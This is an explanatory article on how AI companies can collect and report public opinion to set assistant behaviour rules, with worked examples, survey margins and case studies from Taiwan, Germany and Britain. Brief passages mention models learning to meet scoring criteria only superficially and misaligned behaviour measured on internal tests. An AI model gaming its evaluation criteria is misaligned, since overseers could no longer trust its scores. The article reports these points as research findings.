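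The tests, unlike a bare preference, let anyone see which criterion lowered a model's score. Someone who objects to a criterion can remove it and check whether one model still beats another. Using the scores to train a model would be riskier. Hitzig and colleagues warn that a model could learn to write long responses that meet the criteria only superficially, and that training could amplify participants' biases.

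### Three rules from the same answers

Two companies could collect identical answers and still adopt different rules. In a hypothetical example, 100 people rate three possible default responses to a user who asks for the assistant's political opinion, on a scale from 0 to 10. Sixty people belong to group A and forty to group B, and everyone within a group gives the same ratings. A rating of 6 or more counts as agreement.

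| The assistant should ... | Group A (60 people) | Group B (40 people) | Average rating | First choice of | Share agreeing in A × share agreeing in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| give its opinion | 8 | 0 | 4.8 | 60% | 1 × 0 = 0 |
| set out both sides, then give its opinion | 7 | 5 | 6.2 | nobody | 1 × 0 = 0 |
| set out both sides only | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | 40% | 1 × 1 = 1 |

Majority rule selects the first default, which most people like best. Averaging selects the second, which is nobody's favourite but has no strong opponents. Cross-group agreement selects the third because it is the only one that both groups accept. (The products leave out the small correction that Polis makes for statements with few votes.)

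Each method has a weakness. Majority rule ignores how much group B hates the first default. Averaging assumes that a 7 from one person means the same as a 7 from another. If group B had rated the second default 4 instead of 5, that default's average would have fallen to 5.8 and the third would have won. The result of cross-group agreement depends on which rating counts as agreement. If a 5 were enough, the second and third defaults would tie.

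A lopsided sample also affects the methods differently. If an open call drew 90% of its respondents from group A, the average ratings would be 7.2, 6.8 and 6.0, so averaging would now select the first default, as majority rule would. Cross-group agreement would still select the third, as long as enough people from group B replied for the software to identify them as a group.

Letting each group block what it cannot accept seems fairer than a bare majority when setting a default that affects everyone. But this method will tend to produce mild rules, and when every option has a group against it, the company has to make the decision itself.

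### Respondents from many countries

The choice of whose ratings to count also changed which models ranked highest in the PRISM dataset, which Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues published in 2024. The dataset records 1,500 people from 75 countries talking with 21 language models and rating their replies.

Suppose, for example, that 60% of Americans prefer model X to model Y, but only 44% of people elsewhere do. If Americans make up half of the raters, X wins with 52%. If they make up a third, as in OpenAI's project, X loses with 49%. A company that used these ratings to choose or train a model would be deciding whose views count, even if it wrote no rules.

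The Collective Intelligence Project's Global Dialogues try to bring in more of the world, and the organisation uses the answers in evaluations of AI models, including through its testing platform, Weval. A round of about 1,000 people over 70 countries has an average of about 14 people per country. Even if those 14 were a random sample, the margin of error on a figure of 50% would be

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{14}} \approx 0.26,$$

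or 26 points. A test that marked a model on how well it predicted opinion in each country would often be marking it against noise.

The combined answers are more precise, but they raise the problem of standing again. If every country supplies 14 people, Luxembourg counts as much as India. Weighting by population instead gives the 14 Indian respondents a large effect on the result. Such a survey is more useful for finding questions on which people in different regions seem to disagree. Researchers can then put those questions to larger samples in a few countries.

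### Consulting scholars and clergy

Anthropic's recent work on Claude's constitution has relied more on consultation than on counting responses. Staff sought outside comments when they wrote the January 2026 version. Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* describes the meetings that grew out of those comments, with scholars, clergy, philosophers and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. Anthropic planned to bring in legal scholars, psychologists, writers and civic institutions next. It hopes the conversations will inform the constitution, the values it trains Claude to have and the behaviour it chooses to test.

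Anthropic chose whom to approach for these consultations instead of drawing a sample or issuing an open call. The results therefore cannot be used to estimate how many people hold a view, and people it did not approach did not have an equal chance to speak. Anthropic says it included a cross-section of political beliefs and does not want to align Claude with any one tradition. Still, clergy and scholars may not think like ordinary members of their own communities, let alone like people who belong to no such community.

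A small group of experts can offer ideas that a questionnaire probably wouldn't produce. In one session, scholars of neuroscience and character formation discussed how a mentor can act as an external conscience for someone under pressure. Anthropic then gave Claude a tool it could call during a task for a short reminder of its ethical commitments. Claude tended to use it just before consequential actions, and misaligned behaviour was markedly less common on several internal tests when the tool was built into its decision-making. Anthropic has not yet established how much of the improvement came from the reminder and how much from pausing to reflect.

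If further tests confirm the improvement, it will not matter that the scholars who inspired the tool were unrepresentative. But tests like these cannot determine whether an assistant should share its political opinions, so a company that consults people to set that default has to defend its choice of whom to ask.

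## Combining the methods and reporting the result

A company can most easily defend its choice of whom to ask if it bases that choice on the claim it wants to make. Staff who draft their main claim before collecting answers can pick a method capable of supporting it, and will find it harder to overstate the results afterwards.

### Choosing a method

The table matches each of the four claims to a method. The survey figures come from prices and timetables given earlier, but the figures for open calls and panels are rough assumptions.

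| What the company wants to say | Method | Typical speed | Typical cost | Main error | Check that exposes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How many people hold a view | Random sample | A week from a standing panel, five months by post | $3,000 for three questions on a shared survey | People who reply differ from people who don't | Compare the sample with official figures that the weights did not use |
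| Which views and reasons exist | Open call with a blank text box | One to two months | Mostly staff time, at two minutes a reply | Some groups never hear of the call | Ask respondents about themselves and look for missing groups |
| What people would think once informed | Deliberative panel | Three to six months | $100,000 or more | The briefing leans one way, or outside events change opinions | Use a control group, and give half the discussion groups a briefing by critics |
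| People had a say | Open call with a published response | As for an open call, plus time to decide | Little more than an open call | Affected people never hear of it, or nobody reads the replies in time | Ask a random sample whether they had heard of the call, and list what it changed |

A company with little money should usually buy three survey questions and put up a simple form. It should drop the panel first, because even a panel without a control group costs more than the survey and form together, and it cannot show that information changed anyone's mind. A company that only wants to find confusing passages in its behaviour document can use the form alone.

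### A combined design for the running example

A company with more money can run the methods in sequence. In the invented country, it starts with an open call on what an assistant should do when a user asks for its opinion on a contested political question. Staff turn the 100,000 replies into four candidate rules: the assistant should give its opinion, set out both sides, explain how its training may affect its answer, or decline to discuss the question.

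The company then asks a random sample of 2,000 adults about the four rules, with a fifth question about AI use. Respondents judge each rule separately, so they can support more than one. Before seeing any results, the company announces that it will draft any rule with at least 65% support, drop any rule with less than 35%, and send the rest to a panel. If 78% want the explanation about training, 71% want both sides, 40% want the opinion and 15% want the assistant to decline, only the opinion rule goes to the panel.

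| Stage | Time | Budget | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open call | 8 weeks, half of them for reading | $40,000 (assumed) | None, because the replies do not estimate public support |
| Random sample of 2,000 | 4 weeks | $10,000 at NORC's prices, plus $10,000 for testing the questions (assumed) | 2.9 points for all adults, 5.4 for regular AI users |
| Panel of 150 with a control group of 210 | 12 weeks | $150,000 (assumed) | 8.7 points on the effect of the event |
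| Decision and published response | 4 weeks | $10,000 (assumed) | None |

The whole exercise takes 28 weeks and costs $220,000, most of it for the panel. The survey price is based on buying the same five questions on two weekly surveys of 1,000 adults each. The panel budget is $300 per member, $25 per person in the control group, and $100,000 for recruitment, briefing, software and analysis.

The survey margins include a design effect of 1.81, the figure from the NORC survey described earlier. This makes the margin for the roughly 600 regular users too wide to show that their 54% was a majority. Without the design effect, the margin would be 4.0 points, just small enough to show it.

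The company can recruit the panel from the survey's respondents if the survey firm agrees to contact them again. A third of the people YouGov interviewed for Meta's forum expressed interest in attending, which here would give about 670 volunteers. The company would then randomly assign 386 of them to the event and 284 to the control group. If participation matched the rates at Meta's forum, 39% of those invited would come and 74% of the control group would complete both questionnaires, leaving 150 people at the event and 210 in the control group. The unequal drop-out would be a weakness, as it was at Meta's forum.

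In an earlier example, support among 150 panel members rose from 40% to 50%, with a margin of 6.3 points on the change. Allowing for members of the same discussion group influencing one another (a design effect of 1.45) raises that to 7.6. If a tenth of the control group change their answers, in roughly equal numbers each way, the margin on the control group's change is $1.96\sqrt{0.10/210} \approx 0.043$, or 4.3 points. The margin on the difference between the two changes is

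$$\sqrt{7.6^2 + 4.3^2} \approx 8.7 \text{ points}.$$

Even a 10-point rise would therefore barely count as an effect of the event. A panel that ends evenly split has not chosen a rule either, so the company has to choose one and give its own reasons. It might adopt the two-sided default and the explanation about training, but reject the rule that the assistant volunteer its own view. Its published response should state the rejected rule, the support for it (40% of adults and 50% of the panel) and the strongest argument for it.

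### Measuring the self-selection error directly

The four rules don't yet exist when the open call begins, so the company should reopen its form while the survey is running and ask the survey's questions there, with the same wording, answer options and order. If the form again shows 52% in favour of an opinionated assistant and the random sample shows 40%, the self-selection error is about 12 points. The random sample's margin of error is 2.9 points, so the self-selection error probably lies between 9 and 15 points. This assumes that the random sample is unbiased; if it isn't, the comparison measures the difference between the two samples' biases.

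Comparing the form with the random sample group by group shows whether weighting would help. If 54% of regular AI users and 34% of other adults say yes in both, weighting the form by AI use will correct its result. If the form's respondents are 6 points more likely to say yes than others in their own group, as in an earlier example, the weighted result is still 46%. A random sample result of 40% reveals the remaining error, because the 6-point gap is twice the sample's margin of error.

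The company should repeat several questions, because the error can differ between questions. It doesn't need to survey 2,000 people just for this. With 1,000, the margin of error would be 4.1 points, small enough to detect an error of 12 points.

The BBC's Great British Class Survey used two samples in a similar way. Savage et al. analysed its 161,400 web responses together with a parallel face-to-face national survey. Devine and Snee, in *Doing the Great British Class Survey*, explain that the researchers commissioned the national survey to deal with the skew in the web sample. The researchers also found the skew useful, because it gave them unusually detailed data on the most privileged people in Britain. An AI company could likewise use an open form to study its heaviest users, as long as it did not treat them as representative of the public.

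### Combinations tried in Taiwan and Germany

In March 2024, Taiwan's government combined random invitations with a deliberative poll on how large online platforms should use AI to protect "information integrity", roughly the reliability of what people see online. It used its official short code, 111, to send 200,000 text messages to random numbers. According to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *「Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity」Citizens’ Deliberative Assembly*, 1,760 people gave valid replies, or about nine for every 1,000 messages. The organisers selected participants from this group to match the population by sex, age and region. They also planned to recruit about 50 digital professionals through companies and online networks rather than through the random messages.

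On 23 March, 447 people met in 44 groups for an afternoon on Stanford's video platform. They watched two short videos, discussed policy options using a briefing that experts had reviewed, and asked a panel of scholars questions. Liu (2024), in *Deliberative Polling on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity*, reports that 436 stayed throughout and completed both the before and after questionnaires.

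One topic was whether to strengthen platforms' self-regulation or government supervision. Afterwards, 85.3% agreed that platforms should bear primary responsibility for information integrity, and 86.2% agreed that the government should. At least 71% must have agreed with both statements, so the answers did not establish which approach to prefer.

The digital ministry's own figures show that the 447 participants did not mirror the population by education, although Audrey Tang, Taiwan's digital minister at the time, has described them as mirroring it in this and other respects. About 88% had a college or graduate degree. The organisers wanted about 54% to need a computer or the internet at work, to match the country's employees, but 93% did. The weights covered sex, age and region, so they could not correct for either difference.

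On 17 April the Ministry of Digital Affairs met Meta, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. It says Meta and OpenAI preliminarily agreed to submit language models to Taiwan's AI evaluation centre. The ministry also linked the assembly to a draft anti-fraud law that would make platforms disclose deepfakes in advertisements. The law took effect on 31 July. Baker McKenzie's *Taiwan* lists banks, telecoms firms and online gaming companies among the businesses the law covers, so lawmakers clearly had wider reasons for passing it. The ministry does not identify any clause that assembly participants changed.

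Germany's Forum against Fakes, also in 2024, held an open online call before its citizens' assembly. About 200,000 people took part and submitted around 1,600 suggestions for tackling disinformation, according to Mehr Demokratie, a German group that promotes direct democracy. The public then voted on 28 of the assembly's draft recommendations. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *623,000 online votes* reports that more than 200,000 people took part in this vote too, an average of about three votes each. The foundation, which ran the project, argues that online participation gives an assembly's results more political weight. That may be true, but a survey of a random sample on the 28 proposals would have been better evidence of what Germans thought of them.

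### When the methods disagree

If two methods give different percentages, the company should compare the questions first, because that costs nothing. In 2024, two online polls, each of about 1,000 likely voters, gave opposite results on SB 1047, a California bill to regulate developers of large AI models. In August, Rosenblatt's *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (2024) reported 28% support and 46% opposition. A month later, AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* reported 62% support and 25% opposition.

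Rosenblatt's question included the claim that small startups might have to pay tens of millions of dollars in fines if they didn't implement "orders from state bureaucrats", but no argument for the bill. When The American Prospect asked about the wording, the California Chamber of Commerce replied that the wording came directly from the bill. AIPI, a think tank that favours regulation, wrote its question with Dean Ball, a sceptic of AI regulation, and included arguments from both sides. This was much fairer, though the question mentioned biological weapons and left out the opponents' argument that companies might leave California. Opinion could also have changed during the month. A company facing such a gap can rule out this explanation by giving each wording to a random half of one sample.

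Even when the questions match, the respondents may come from different populations. In 2003 Britain held a public debate, *GM Nation?*, on growing genetically modified (GM) crops. In *Using surveys in public participation processes for risk decision-making*, Pidgeon, Poortinga and colleagues (2005) compared more than 36,000 questionnaires that people had chosen to fill in with equivalent answers from a sample of 1,363 people. They concluded that the open responses did not fully represent British opinion, which included considerable ambivalence as well as outright opposition. According to Ipsos' *GM Food*, 36% of the sample opposed GM food, 13% supported it and 39% neither opposed nor supported it. More than half said they had mixed feelings, and people with mixed feelings have less reason to fill in a questionnaire.

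The open responses had still identified real concerns. In FoodNavigator's *British opposition to GM over-estimated, claims report* (2004), Nick Pidgeon said the survey's results broadly matched several of the debate's main conclusions. For example, 85% of the sample thought people knew too little about long-term effects on health.

The comparison had two weaknesses that a company could avoid. The 1,363 people were a quota sample rather than a random one, and the interviews took place after the debate had ended. Another poll by the same firm had found 46% opposed to GM food in June, 10 points more than the later survey found. A company should collect the open responses and the random-sample answers in the same weeks.

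Information can also change people's opinions. In Taiwan's assembly, support for making platforms disclose the algorithms they use to analyse content fell from 83.1% to 55.6%. The ministry reported no control group, so the discussion may not have caused the whole fall. But support for most other proposals changed by less than 10 points, so a general change of mood that afternoon is unlikely to explain a 27.5-point drop.

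A company with such a result should publish both figures rather than their average, because they describe opinion before and after the discussion. It can then find the argument that seems to have persuaded people and show it to a random half of a new survey sample. If support falls in that half too, the company will know that the argument persuades people who never attended an event. If it doesn't, the company should be more hesitant to use the panel's figure as a reason to overrule the public.

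### What a report should disclose

Readers could see why the SB 1047 polls disagreed because both pollsters had published their questions. But Rosenblatt's memo did not name a sponsor. AAPOR's *Items for Immediate Disclosure* (2026) requires researchers to publish their results with the questions, the sponsor, the dates, how they contacted people and a statement of the study's limitations. The table shows what the company in the running example might disclose, with invented details.

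| | Open call | Random survey |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | The company paid for it and ran it | The company paid, and a survey firm ran it |
| Population | Everyone who saw the form | All adults in the country |
| Selection | Volunteers | A random draw from a panel recruited at random |
| Number invited | Unknown; 100,000 replied | 4,000; 2,000 replied |
| Exact wording | The whole form, including its introduction | The whole questionnaire, in order |
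| Weighting | None | Age, sex, region, education and AI use, with the source of each target |
| Exclusions | 1,900 repeat entries | 30 people who rushed |
| Use of AI | A model sorted replies by theme, and staff checked 1,000 of them | None |
| Data access | Replies whose writers agreed to publication | Answers without identifying details, within a year |
| Effect on decisions | Rules and changes that came from replies, and requests refused | Rules that passed or failed the thresholds |

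AAPOR's disclosure standards don't cover how the results affected decisions, but people who gave up their time to influence a rule have a good claim to know. The standards let researchers withhold the figures needed to calculate a response rate until someone requests them, and then allow 30 days to release them. A company should publish these figures at once, because "2,000 adults" could be half of those invited or one in a hundred. If it used a standing panel, it should also report how many people refused to join or later left.

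AAPOR's rules on AI matter for companies that use their own models as interviewers. AAPOR requires researchers to disclose the instructions they gave a chatbot, what the AI did, and how people checked its work. It also reserves the words "poll" and "survey" for data that come mainly from human respondents, so a company that asked AI agents to answer for the public could not call the result a poll.

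AAPOR members must also correct distortions of their findings by clients. If the company announced that most adults wanted an opinionated assistant, a survey firm bound by the code would have to object. Some newsrooms have stricter standards. ABC News requires a probability sample in nearly all cases and asks for the full questionnaire and complete results.

### Rewording an overclaim

After the open call, a press officer might write: "More than 100,000 people have spoken, and the public wants AI that shares its political opinions." An accurate version would be:

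> Of the 100,000 people who chose to answer our online form, 52% said an assistant should give its opinion on a contested political question when a user asks. Nine in ten of those who answered the form were regular AI users. In a random survey of 2,000 adults in the same weeks, 40% said so, with a margin of error of 2.9 points after weighting.

The subject is now the people who answered. "Said" replaces "wants" because the form offered only yes or no. The new version also restores the condition that a user has to ask, which the press officer had dropped.

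If the company had no random survey, it should replace the last sentence with "We do not know how other adults would answer." Changing "the public" to "our users" would not be enough, because users who fill in a form about politics may differ from those who ignore it. "People told us" is true, but most readers will take it to mean people in general.

The company would do better to open its announcement with a claim the open call can support. It could write, for example, that respondents proposed that the assistant explain how its training may affect its answers, that nobody on the company's staff had thought of this, and that the behaviour document now includes the rule.
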